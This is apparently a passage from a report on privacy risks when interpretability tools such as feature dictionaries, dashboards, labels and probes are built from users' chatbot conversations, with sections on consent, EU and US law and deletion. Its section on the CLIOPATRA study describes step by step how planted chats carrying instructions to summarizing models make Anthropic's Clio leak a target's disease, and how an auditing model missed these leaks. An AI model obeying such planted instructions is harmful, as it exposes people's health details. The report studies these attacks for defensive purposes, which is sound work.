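Scoring labels can involve more text than writing them. The language-specific project paid about $50 to label and score 540 features, $45 of it for scoring. The feature being scored did not fire on half of the scoring passages. In a pipeline that used chats, the labelling company would therefore also receive messages from people whose conversations had nothing to do with the feature.

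Paulo and colleagues used an open model, as did *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A team can run an open model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send the text elsewhere. A company with its own strong model can also keep the text in-house. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, for example, GPT-5 interprets the web documents that activate a feature most strongly.

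If the passages come from a public dataset, sending them to another company for labelling adds little exposure, since that company could have downloaded them anyway. If they come from a kidney clinic's private logs, the labelling request itself would disclose patients' words to a company the patients may never have dealt with.

### Goodfire's dictionary on Neuronpedia

Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B was trained on chats, and anyone can browse its features on Neuronpedia, search the labels by word, or enter text to see which features the text activates. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announces dashboards and labels for the dictionary. The site also offers its dashboards and labels for download.

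Neuronpedia's feature pages list LMSYS-Chat-1M as the source of the dashboard text, which consists of 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. If every prompt comes from a different conversation, the sample draws on about 1% of the dataset's conversations, so a person with one conversation in the dataset has about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

Anyone who is in the sample has a much higher chance of appearing somewhere on the site. If the page for each of the dictionary's 65,536 features showed 20 passages, the number of places to fill per prompt would be

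$$\frac{65{,}536 \times 20}{10{,}000} \approx 131$$

Some features never fire, and some prompts would appear in far more places than others, but few would be missing entirely. A 128-token prompt is also long enough to contain Ines's entire message.

The labels themselves are mostly uninformative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the labels for these three features:

| Feature | Label |
|---|---|
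| 33669 | "instruction that describes" |
| 45033 | "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres" |
| 65279 | "running large models" |

None of them identifies anyone. A fourth feature, 44875, has no label, but visitors to Neuronpedia can click a button to generate one with a Claude model. That click could send a feature's passages to a company that had not yet received them.

The label for feature 45033 lists a fashion brand, the German word for a set of teeth, electric bikes and the French word for trees. The feature is active on 0.158% of tokens, which would be about 2,000 tokens in a sample of this size, so it isn't especially rare. The labelling model seems to have listed words without finding what they had in common. It may have taken them from the passages or from the page's list of tokens that the feature makes the language model more likely to write. If it copied them from the passages, it could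 copy a surname too.

A few pages can't show how often labels or passages contain personal details. No published study seems to have counted such cases, although the public downloads would make counting fairly easy.

### Three labels for one feature

Another dictionary on the site shows how unreliable labels can be. Arditi and Chen, in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, describe dictionaries for two chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia has three labels for feature 28034 at layer 11 of the Llama model:

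| Labelling model | What the label describes |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | "web text" |
| o4-mini | Placeholders for names, such as "NAME_1" and "NAME_2" |
| GPT-4o mini | Ski resorts in the United States with good snow and terrain |

The placeholder label is plausible. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains such placeholders, and Arditi and Chen interpreted their features by running 500,000 samples from it, along with 500,000 from The Pile, through the model. About 30% of the dictionary's training data was also chat, although the page lists only The Pile as the training dataset. If the label is right, one of the dictionary's features represents placeholders left by a redaction program. Like a pasted signature, they recur often enough in the chats for the dictionary to learn a feature for them.

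Such a feature would not reveal the missing names, but its page would group together conversations that may still contain other sensitive details. The redaction filter on WildVis, the search site for public chats, groups conversations in the same way.

The other two labels are good reasons for doubt. o4-mini and GPT-4o mini gave unrelated labels using the same method, and neither label has a score. The ski label reads like a summary of a single passage. If that passage had been someone's message about their health, the label might have summarized the message.

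Labels are therefore weak evidence about the passages behind them. A bland label such as "web text" doesn't mean the passages are harmless, and an alarming label may be wrong. Someone checking a dictionary for personal information would have to search the passages as well as the labels.

### Clio, the closest system anyone has attacked

Nobody appears to have published an attack on a feature-labelling pipeline. The closest system with a tested attack is Clio, which Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude and now calls Anthropic Insights. In Clio, as in a labelling pipeline, language models read real chats and write short descriptions for people who never see the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its main stages:

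1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private information. Anthropic calls the question, and its answer, a facet.
2. Clio converts the answers into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again leaving out private information.
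5. Another model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.

Clio might summarize Ines's message as "The user asked for a letter requesting regular time off work" and group it with a few hundred others in a cluster about writing to employers. It then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Anthropic explains that Stage 3's minimum keeps uncommon topics, which might be specific to individuals, from reaching analysts. A labelling pipeline applies no such minimum to a dictionary's top-activating examples, so a feature that responds to only one person's messages can have its own page.

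Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations, using a model to check for private information, defined as anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. The model found such information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries of single conversations and none of the cluster summaries. The researchers think formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free-form descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and on tests like this one.

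The result depends on the auditor's accuracy. On 1,237 test summaries, the auditor correctly judged whether a summary was private enough 98% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues made the bad examples by inserting invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into safe summaries. The test therefore shows that the auditor catches such details, but it's much weaker evidence that the auditor would catch a combination of facts that only someone who knows the person would recognize.

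These protections also apply only to research uses of Clio. For safety investigations, Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

### How the Cliopatra attack works

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested what happens when someone plants conversations in the data that Clio analyses. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines. Their targets were 100 invented patients, with profiles taken from a synthetic database covering 47 diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a realistic medical chat for each patient, and in each trial they mixed one of these chats with about 1,000 real ones from WildChat.

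The attacker in these experiments knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. They also have the list of 47 possible diseases, know which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size, and can read the published summaries. Most strangers would know less than this about Ines, but a colleague might know her age and have noticed a symptom.

The attacker submits a batch of chats that resemble what the target probably wrote, so that Clio will put them all in the same cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions to the models that process them, meant to make the cluster's summary include the target's medical history. The batch is one chat short of the minimum cluster size, so Clio discards the cluster unless the target's chat joins it. The minimum size is supposed to hide individuals, but here an attacker who sees a summary can infer that the target's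 chat is probably in the cluster.

The researchers ran the attack on versions of Clio built with four model families. An attacker who ignored the summaries and used Claude to guess from the age, gender and symptom was right 22% of the time.

| Models running Clio | Target joined the planted chats | Disease correct, with guessing as a fallback | Attacker confident enough to answer without guessing |
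|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 65% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 19% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 20% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 17% |

In the last column, the attacker answers only when a summary matches the target and mentions a disease. Those answers were all correct for Gemma, Llama and Claude, and 98.4% correct for Qwen. The paper's headline result, nearly 100% precision on up to 65% of chats, comes from this column. But the 65% is for the Qwen version, and the figure for Claude, the family Anthropic uses, is 17%.

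Claude's perfect precision also comes from only 17 answers. If the attacker's true precision were 84%, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right. In practice, errors may be rare because the summary repeats what the target wrote. However, each experiment had one planted patient who matched the attacker's description. In a service with millions of users, a different person of the same age and gender with the same symptom could join the planted chats instead, and the attacker would then attribute that person's illness to the target.

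### What the larger experiments show

The attack became much less successful as the researchers added more chats. In these tests, the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one. With Claude models, the attacker could confidently extract the disease from 26% of the target chats when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. If the largest test also used 100 target chats, its perfect precision is based on two answers.

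Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few people is a serious breach, and that leaks in small experiments are enough reason to doubt the whole design. That standard is fair for a system whose makers promise that its output reveals no private information, but the steep decline matters more for estimating the risk to one user.

The experiments also put the target's chat in the analysed data every time, whereas a real study takes a random sample. Suppose a study includes one conversation in every 1,000. The target's chat then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, and the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to expect 49 of them to be selected. Even if the 2% success rate held, the overall chance of exposing one chosen chat would be

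$$0.02 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

The sampling rate is invented. Someone who planted chats aimed at many people at once might do better overall. The attacker also can't control exactly how many planted chats the study selects. If it selects 1,000, the cluster will pass the minimum with or without the target. The summarizing model reads only about 50 of the answers in the cluster, so the chance that it reads the target's is about 5%.

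Another finding more relevant to labels is that the models often left medical details in the one-conversation summaries, before the attacker had done anything. Claude Haiku 3 left the disease in 49% of the target chats' summaries and the age in 22%. The Qwen model left the disease in 73%. Clio's instructions mention names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses "and so on", so it is debatable whether a model that keeps an illness has disobeyed them. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's makers claim to protect privacy in a much broader sense.

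They also tried the attack on access keys, which the auditor should easily recognize as secrets. With Claude models, they recovered the keys from 56 of 100 invented chats about building an app. But the users in these chats had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which may have made the first summary more likely to include it.

Second, the attacker had confidently extracted a disease from 163 clusters across the four families, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half the top rating. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference. The auditor's explanations were that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and gender are common information, and that the symptoms were generic. Each point is reasonable on its own, but together the details were enough for an attacker who already knew some of them, and the auditor can't know what a particular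 reader knows.

An attack without planted chats has done much worse. Annamalai and colleagues describe an earlier test by the makers of Urania, a system similar to Clio but with a formal privacy guarantee. The attacker in that test knew every chat except the target's, but mostly failed to tell whether the target's chat was in Clio's data. The evidence that Clio's published summaries expose individuals therefore depends on an attacker who can add chats to the data.

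### Anthropic's response and the outside audit

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic questioned how feasible it was but acknowledged the general risk. The company said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in both rounds of summaries, as well as restrictions on who could use Clio.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot that gave outsiders more access. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only cluster descriptions and counts, which Anthropic has also published.

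Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff read every cluster description before sharing it. Anthropic then gave the descriptions to a privacy research group at Imperial College London, with a document defining which harms would count as privacy violations. The group had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. It could not identify any user or find a violation.

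The Imperial researchers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description still contained wording specific to that software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

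Anthropic considered planted chats too, and judged the attack "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant chats or what the research question was. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. A malicious researcher would know the question, but Anthropic reviews each study's design and tests it on WildChat first.

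Annamalai and colleagues are not persuaded. They point out that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance and plant chats for it. They add that Clio's protection depends largely on how hard it is to insert many conversations, possibly millions, and that malicious users have reportedly done this routinely. They also tested a disguised version of the attack, in which the published summary looks like an innocent request. With Claude models, it succeeded almost as often as the original.

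They go too far in saying that Anthropic's report left out this combination of ability and motive, because its appendix discusses both planted chats and malicious researchers. But the appendix discusses them separately, and a researcher who tells a friend what to plant would combine the two. The Imperial team received finished descriptions, so it couldn't test planted chats. Its audit is good evidence that an ordinary reader can't identify people from these descriptions. Clio's main protection against planted chats is that the attack is expensive and unlikely to reach any particular person.

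### From clusters to features

The success rates in the Cliopatra experiments don't apply to feature labels. The attack relies on Clio forming new clusters in each study and keeping only those that reach a minimum size. A dictionary's features are already fixed when labelling begins, and nobody can add chats to LMSYS-Chat-1M because its makers stopped collecting them in 2023. The risk would be greater if a company labelled features using recent logs. Someone could then plant passages that strongly activated a feature for dialysis, and any instructions in them would reach the labelling model alongside other people's messages. This follows from how the pipeline chooses passages, but nobody seems to have tested it.

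The weaknesses in Clio's language models are much more likely to carry over, because a labelling model has the same basic job of describing chats. An instruction to leave out personal details would probably be just as unreliable, and a model that audited the labels could also miss facts that identify someone only in combination. A label usually summarizes dozens of passages, which should blur the details of any one conversation, but this helps very little if they all come from one person. The cluster that the Imperial team traced shows that distinctive wording can survive even when many people contribute to a description. If the wording came from one user's signature, the label could identify that user.

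Clio's good results don't carry over to dashboards, because a dashboard shows parts of conversations to everyone, while no outsider in the pilot saw a conversation. The passages on a dashboard are comparable to Clio's text before any protections were applied, when the auditor found private information in 10% of it. That figure comes from Claude's users and can't be used as an estimate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose makers had already removed some personal details. But if Ines's message appears on a dashboard, anyone can read her diagnosis there without having to trick a summarizing model.

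Anthropic warned the pilot researchers that a model required to find something in every conversation will find it whether or not it is there, and that cluster descriptions tend to assume the worst. Legal guidance, for example, may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Feature labels carry similar risks, because the labelling model has to describe every feature. Ines asked for a letter that left out the reason for her absences, which she had every right to do. Her message could easily appear under a label about deceiving employers, and a colleague who recognized it would learn about her illness and see her falsely accused.

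## Did users agree to this, and what does the law require?

If Ines's diagnosis appeared on a feature page, whether and how she had agreed to that would depend on where she typed the message. WildChat's users clicked twice to allow publication, while visitors to the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M accepted its terms of use. ShareGPT's users pressed a button to share a conversation. On most commercial chatbots, people have to find a setting and switch it off to opt out.

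### How each dataset obtained agreement

WildChat had the most explicit consent procedure. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a consent screen that users had to accept before they could chat. It covered their messages, the replies, and technical details about their device and connection. The makers could use all this for research, service improvement and product development, publish it or share it with third parties, and keep it for as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked users to confirm again: "I agree that my data may be published or shared."

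Anyone who read that sentence knew that strangers might see their messages, but they may not have known how easily strangers could link those messages to each other. Zhao and colleagues write that their precautions make it "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user", but they acknowledge that hashed IP addresses and browser headers could link one user's conversations. A visitor who liked the service because it needed no account might well have agreed to publication assuming they would stay anonymous.

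For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues relied on the website's terms of use, which every visitor had to accept and which allowed the release of conversations. They don't mention asking users to confirm a second time. They hoped the dataset would support research on AI safety and data privacy, among other subjects, so interpretability research fits well within the uses they intended. But a visitor who accepted the terms to try a free chatbot had probably not thought about their conversations being released or used for research.

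The case that users consented is weakest for ShareGPT. Its users chose to share their conversations, but perhaps only with friends to whom they sent the link. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, think that some didn't expect the website to display their chats to the public. They call the collection a "data leak" and compare studying it to studying leaked passwords. They still used the data to learn what people disclose, but avoided quoting any conversation word for word. Few interpretability papers that print top-activating examples take that precaution.

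### Chatbots that train on conversations by default

Chatbot companies have far more conversations than any public dataset contains. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because it comes from a notice in the chat window, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Google offers a clear way to opt out.

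Most of the documents date from May 2025, but little has changed overall. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots still used consumers' conversations for training by default in late September 2026. Anthropic had been the exception until it changed its policy in autumn 2025. It now keeps chats for five years if users let it train on them and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes this training as something users "choose to allow", whereas King and colleagues classify it as an opt-out.

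An opt-out protects only people who know about it. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users in the summer of 2023, most didn't know they could stop ChatGPT from training on their conversations. The controls may be better known now, but they still have gaps. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out covers only new conversations, and later rating a reply with a thumbs up or down may release the whole conversation for training. Anthropic can also use chats it has flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out.

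Business accounts have the opposite default, so if Ines's school had paid for one, OpenAI would not train on her message unless the school opted in. Because she used her own free account, OpenAI can train on it until she opts out in her settings.

### Does "research" include a dictionary?

Policies usually allow a company to use chats for "research" or to "improve our models". Nobody seems to have asked a court whether those words cover training a sparse autoencoder on chats. It helps to consider separately whether the company may train the tool internally, publish it, and publish chat text alongside it.

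Training inside the company is the easiest to justify. WildChat's consent screen mentions research, which would ordinarily include interpretability. Company policies can be harder to interpret. In its *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, Anthropic promised not to train its models on users' chats without permission, apart from flagged and reported ones. It separately allowed itself to use chats for research "excluding model training", with no opt-in. A dictionary is a trained network, so a user could reasonably think that the promise covered it. The company could reply that "our models" meant Claude, and that a dictionary was a research instrument. On that interpretation, Anthropic could have trained a dictionary on the messages of a user who had never agreed to training. There is no evidence that it relied on this interpretation.

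More recent wording comes closer to naming interpretability research. In its November 2026 policy for people who don't use its services, Anthropic lists research into how AI models "operate and behave" as one of its uses of personal data in training material, and says it publishes its findings. The training material includes chats that users have allowed it to train on. Anthropic decides how long to keep the data partly by how long it needs to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". An earlier clause, quoted by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, allowed Anthropic to use flagged chats to "advance AI safety research" even after a user had opted out.

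Publishing findings is different from publishing the messages behind them. WildChat's users explicitly agreed to publication, so showing a passage from WildChat on a dashboard is at least within the terms they accepted. It would be a stretch to treat "improve our models" as permission to print Ines's message on a public page. Releasing a dictionary's weights falls between the two, and how much it matters depends on what, if anything, the weights retain about her.

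### People who agreed to nothing

A checkbox shown to the user can't record the agreement of other people mentioned in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe a ShareGPT user who pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions, including the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. Unlike the user, who had at least installed the ShareGPT extension, the staff member had only answered an email.

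Anthropic's policy for non-users offers them rights to see, correct or delete their data, or to object to its use, depending on where they live, but they would first have to suspect that they were in the data. European law generally requires an organization that gets personal data from a source other than the person it describes to tell that person. It makes an exception when this would take disproportionate effort, especially in research. Most projects with a million conversations and no contact details could probably rely on that exception.

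### Can public data do any further harm?

Researchers who train on public chats can argue that their tools add no privacy risk, because anyone could already download the conversations. This is right for membership inference, since anyone could use a text search to check whether a conversation is in the training data.

The argument is much less convincing for passages. Ines's message is public as one of a million conversations in a download, but hardly anyone who knows her will see it there. A dashboard can show it to people who have never heard of the dataset, and a misleading label would add something false that wasn't in the download.

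A stronger objection is that a new use can itself be a harm. King and colleagues cite Khan and Hanna, who argue that people lose control over their information when others reuse it without consent and outside its original context. Zhang and colleagues use a related theory, contextual integrity, under which the acceptability of a disclosure depends on the setting, the people involved, the kind of information and the terms on which it was shared. Ines told a chatbot about her dialysis so that it could write a letter that didn't mention it. Her colleagues reading that sentence on a dashboard would break the terms on which she shared it, even though every word was already online.

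WildChat conversations have already reached audiences that the users probably didn't foresee. *AI Fiction in the Wild* comes with a labelled collection of users' requests for fiction, including erotica, and a public website for exploring them. The essay also prints one user's successive drafts of the same story, each with its date and time. The user had agreed to publication, and literary scholarship is research, but someone who typed a fantasy into an anonymous chatbot may not have expected literary scholars to compare the drafts.

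Treating every unforeseen use as a serious harm would rule out all research on public chats, including the studies that found personal details in WildChat. A more workable test is whether the new use makes a person easier to find or shows their words to people who might know them. Publishing a searchable page of verbatim messages often does at least one of these, while releasing a dictionary's weights usually does neither.

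King and colleagues note that European data protection law covers personal data that is already public, while California's main privacy law excludes most of it.

### What the dataset licences forbid

Researchers who download LMSYS-Chat-1M must accept a licence that permits research and commercial use, including developing machine-learning models, so they are allowed to train a dictionary on the data. But the licence forbids trying to identify anyone in the data or to infer sensitive personal information about them. A team that ran a probe for kidney disease over the conversations to see who was ill would probably break that condition, even if it never published the results.

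The licence also forbids users of the dataset to distribute, disclose or host it for third parties. It is unclear whether this covers excerpts. A few sentences in a paper look like ordinary quotation, but a dashboard built from 10,000 prompts is harder to judge, as is sending thousands of passages to another company for labelling. The dataset's makers may have given some projects permission, and they don't appear to have objected publicly to any dashboard.

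The makers can also require anyone with a copy of the conversations to delete it at any time and confirm the deletion in writing. Ines could reach every licensed copy this way if the makers were willing to use the clause for one person. Because the clause refers to the conversations, it probably wouldn't oblige anyone to destroy a dictionary trained on them.

WildChat's current licence is much more permissive. The Allen Institute first released the dataset under its own licence and later switched to the Open Data Commons Attribution License, which lets people copy and republish the data if they credit the source. This leaves dashboard makers with less to worry about, but it also weakens protection for people whose conversations are in the dataset if they change their minds about sharing them.

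### The European tests

If Ines lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. It covers any information about a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. That includes her message while her name is in it, and probably even after redaction, because few schools employ a teacher who is on dialysis every other Tuesday and that detail could identify her.

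Under the principle of **purpose limitation**, an organization must collect personal data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Scientific research is presumed compatible with the original purpose if the researchers use suitable safeguards, such as removing identifying details where they can. This presumption helps a team that trains a dictionary to study refusals, but it helps less if the team then sells a product built on the dictionary or publishes passages that its research didn't need.

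An organization that lacks users' consent can often rely on a legitimate interest instead. The interest must be real and lawful, the project must need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Making chatbots safer easily meets the first condition, but it is harder to show that a project needs chat data. Kissane and colleagues' results support using some, but OpenAI's persona dictionary worked without any in its training set, and Google DeepMind found that a small amount was enough. None of these results suggests that a project needs to publish what users wrote.

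Health information has stronger protection, so a legitimate interest alone is not enough to use it. An organization must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or research with a specific basis in EU or national law. Another exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to people who had knowingly chosen to show their information to an unlimited audience. WildChat's pop-up might satisfy that test, but a ShareGPT link meant for one friend probably would not. Ines cannot meet the test on her sister's behalf, because her sister would have to make the information about her illness public herself.

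In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators should consider everyone who might realistically try to get the data, and be more cautious about a model that anyone can download.

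The Board expects developers to document their evidence, including tests against membership inference, extraction and model inversion. The makers of dictionaries so far seem to have only theoretical arguments, which would make this expectation hard to meet.

If a developer can show that a model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board accepts that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's use, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Regulators can fine a developer who cannot show this, or order the developer to retrain or erase the model, and anyone who deploys such a model should check how it was made.

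**Pseudonymized data.** The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key. In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. But the board could identify them, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments.

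This ruling might help a company that sends redacted chats to an outside labelling model. The company would still have to tell its users that it shares their chats, and the labelling company could identify some of them from what they wrote. The ruling is less likely to help with stored activations than it may seem, because a recipient with the right model can often turn them back into text, including names. It gives little help to a public dashboard, whose readers could include people who know the user, such as Ines's head teacher.

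These tests lead to different answers for different artifacts. The table lists the most likely answers, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of them.

| | Dictionary weights | Probe for kidney disease | Ines's message as an example passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it personal data? | Probably not, if her message appeared once; less certain for text repeated hundreds of times | The weights probably aren't, if they come from thousands of people; a score attached to a user is | Yes, and probably still yes without her name |
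| What would justify it? | A research interest, plus an exception for the health details in the training chats | For scoring users, explicit consent or another health exception | Her explicit consent, or a clear decision by her to make it public |
| What could she have erased? | The source chat; the weights only if they retain her details | Any score the company has stored about her | The passage, and any label that describes her |

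A probe can therefore be anonymous as a file and still produce health data every time someone runs it. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself, so calling the probe's score a guess wouldn't exempt a company from the rules.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would write a version of the pseudonymization ruling into the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't count as personal for an organization that couldn't reasonably identify anyone from it. Another would confirm that developing AI can be a legitimate interest and give people an unconditional right to object to that use of their data. A third would allow health details and other sensitive data to remain in AI training sets if developers had tried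 to keep them out and removing them would take disproportionate effort.

The last change would make it much easier to train a dictionary on chats lawfully. It wouldn't excuse a dashboard, because developers would have to keep the leftover data from reaching other people. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they thought went beyond the court's ruling. The existing rules apply until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a final text of the Commission's proposals and it takes effect.

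### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC made a company delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on that data.

The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had used some of those photos to develop its own technology. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

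A similar order could easily cover a dictionary or a probe. The FTC didn't have to show that anyone could recover a face from Everalbum's models, because the aim was to stop the company from profiting from data it shouldn't have used. A company could therefore have to delete a dictionary under American law even if it had memorized nobody's data and European law treated it as anonymous. But these cases ended in settlements, not court rulings, and King and colleagues found no such action against a major chatbot developer. An order would also bind only the company, not the people who had downloaded its dictionary.

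### Lee Luda

The closest real case is Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched in December 2020. Hundreds of thousands of people talked to it. Some noticed what seemed to be real names and addresses in its replies, and Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks.

The messages came from Scatter Lab's earlier apps, including one called Science of Love. Its users had uploaded their private conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to find out how much a partner liked them. The country's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop the chatbot, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. In April 2021, the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,000.

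Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed because the apps' privacy policies mentioned developing new services. The regulator rejected this because people who wanted an opinion on their love lives could not have expected their messages to end up in a chatbot. The partners they were messaging hadn't uploaded anything. A company that cited "improving our models" to justify publishing users' chats on a dashboard would be making much the same argument, though a regulator elsewhere might decide differently.

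The Lee Luda leak happened because the chatbot chose its replies from a database of about 100 million real sentences, most of them lightly processed if at all, although it is sometimes described as an AI that memorized its training data. The equivalent in an interpretability project would be the example passages, not the weights. Scatter Lab had also posted a small sample of the messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as part of a project for other developers. The people who posted it seem to have thought of the text as data, but it contained first names and place names, and the regulator found that posting it was unlawful too.

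### What happens when someone asks for deletion

Suppose Ines asks a chatbot company to delete her conversation after a research team has trained a dictionary on it. The company can remove the chat from her history and, in time, from its servers. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future model training, but that promise doesn't cover models it has already trained. King and colleagues point out that a company may keep benefiting from deleted data through such models. It may also keep benefiting through a dictionary trained on the data.

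To respond thoroughly, the company would need to find not just the original log but also her activations on the research team's disk, the passages on any dashboard and the labels written from them. If the team had shuffled its activations and kept no record of which conversation each came from, it could find hers only by running her message through the model again and searching for matches. The simplest way to comply would be to delete the whole file of activations.

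It is less clear whether she can demand a new dictionary. The GDPR's right to erasure covers personal data, so it applies to the dictionary's weights only if they contain some. The law also allows researchers to refuse when deletion would make their work impossible or seriously impair it. Retraining a large dictionary because of one message might meet that standard, but removing one of 20 passages from a web page would not. Anthropic already warns that technical complexity may prevent it from correcting false statements its language models make about a person.

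If the company has published her data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it that she wants it erased. It could contact a site that hosts its dashboard, but usually not everyone who had downloaded the files.

Ines would have trouble asking for her data to be removed from an anonymous dataset. She had no account on the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the released files contain nothing that links a conversation to her. The GDPR lets an organization turn down a request if it can't tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies more information. Ines could send a copy of her message, if she had kept one, and explain that she is the teacher it describes, but this would reveal her name and diagnosis to the dataset's makers.

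## How can such tools be built and released more safely?

By the time Ines asks for deletion, the project has already made most of the choices that expose her. A team can do more to protect her earlier, when it chooses and prepares the training text, trains the tool and decides what to publish. It needs safeguards at several of these stages because each safeguard blocks only some of the ways her details could get out. For example, leaving chats out of the training data protects a dictionary's weights, but a dashboard could still display those chats.

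### Training without real chats

A tool can't memorize messages it never trained on. In 2025, Goodfire built probes on this principle for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to filter personal details out of messages to its AI agents. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the probes mark each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

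The probes were trained only on examples written by a language model, and real customers' messages appeared only in the final test. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the agent's main model. The best ones took as input the strengths of features from a dictionary, which Goodfire had trained on English and Japanese web pages rather than chats. Goodfire focused mainly on recall, the share of personal details that a method finds, because a missed address matters more than a false alarm.

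| Method | Recall on real messages |
|---|---|
| Probe on dictionary features | Highest of the probes, and equal to the fine-tuned model when the boundaries of each detail had to match exactly |
| DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task | Highest when finding half of a detail was enough |
| Attention probes, which combine information from several tokens | Lower than the probe on dictionary features |
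| Probe on raw activations | Hurt most by the change from synthetic to real messages |

The best probe scored 96% on F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The Llama model used with the probe scored 51% when Goodfire asked it to find the personal details itself. Commercial models that did about as well as the probe cost 10 to 500 times as much to run. Rakuten deployed the probes.

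This is good evidence that a useful probe doesn't need real users' data. Goodfire had no probe trained on real messages for comparison, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by training on synthetic examples. Probes on dictionary features may not outperform probes on raw activations in other settings. Most earlier studies found that they generalize no better, and in Goodfire's own tests their advantage disappeared on English-only text.

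Whether a dictionary needs to be trained on chats is less clear. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports a test on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Researchers replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from two dictionaries, one built for the base model and one for the chat model. The model's predictions got worse by nearly the same amount with both. However, both dictionaries were trained on pretraining documents, so the test shows that a dictionary can carry over from one version of a model to another, but not what training on chat text would have added.

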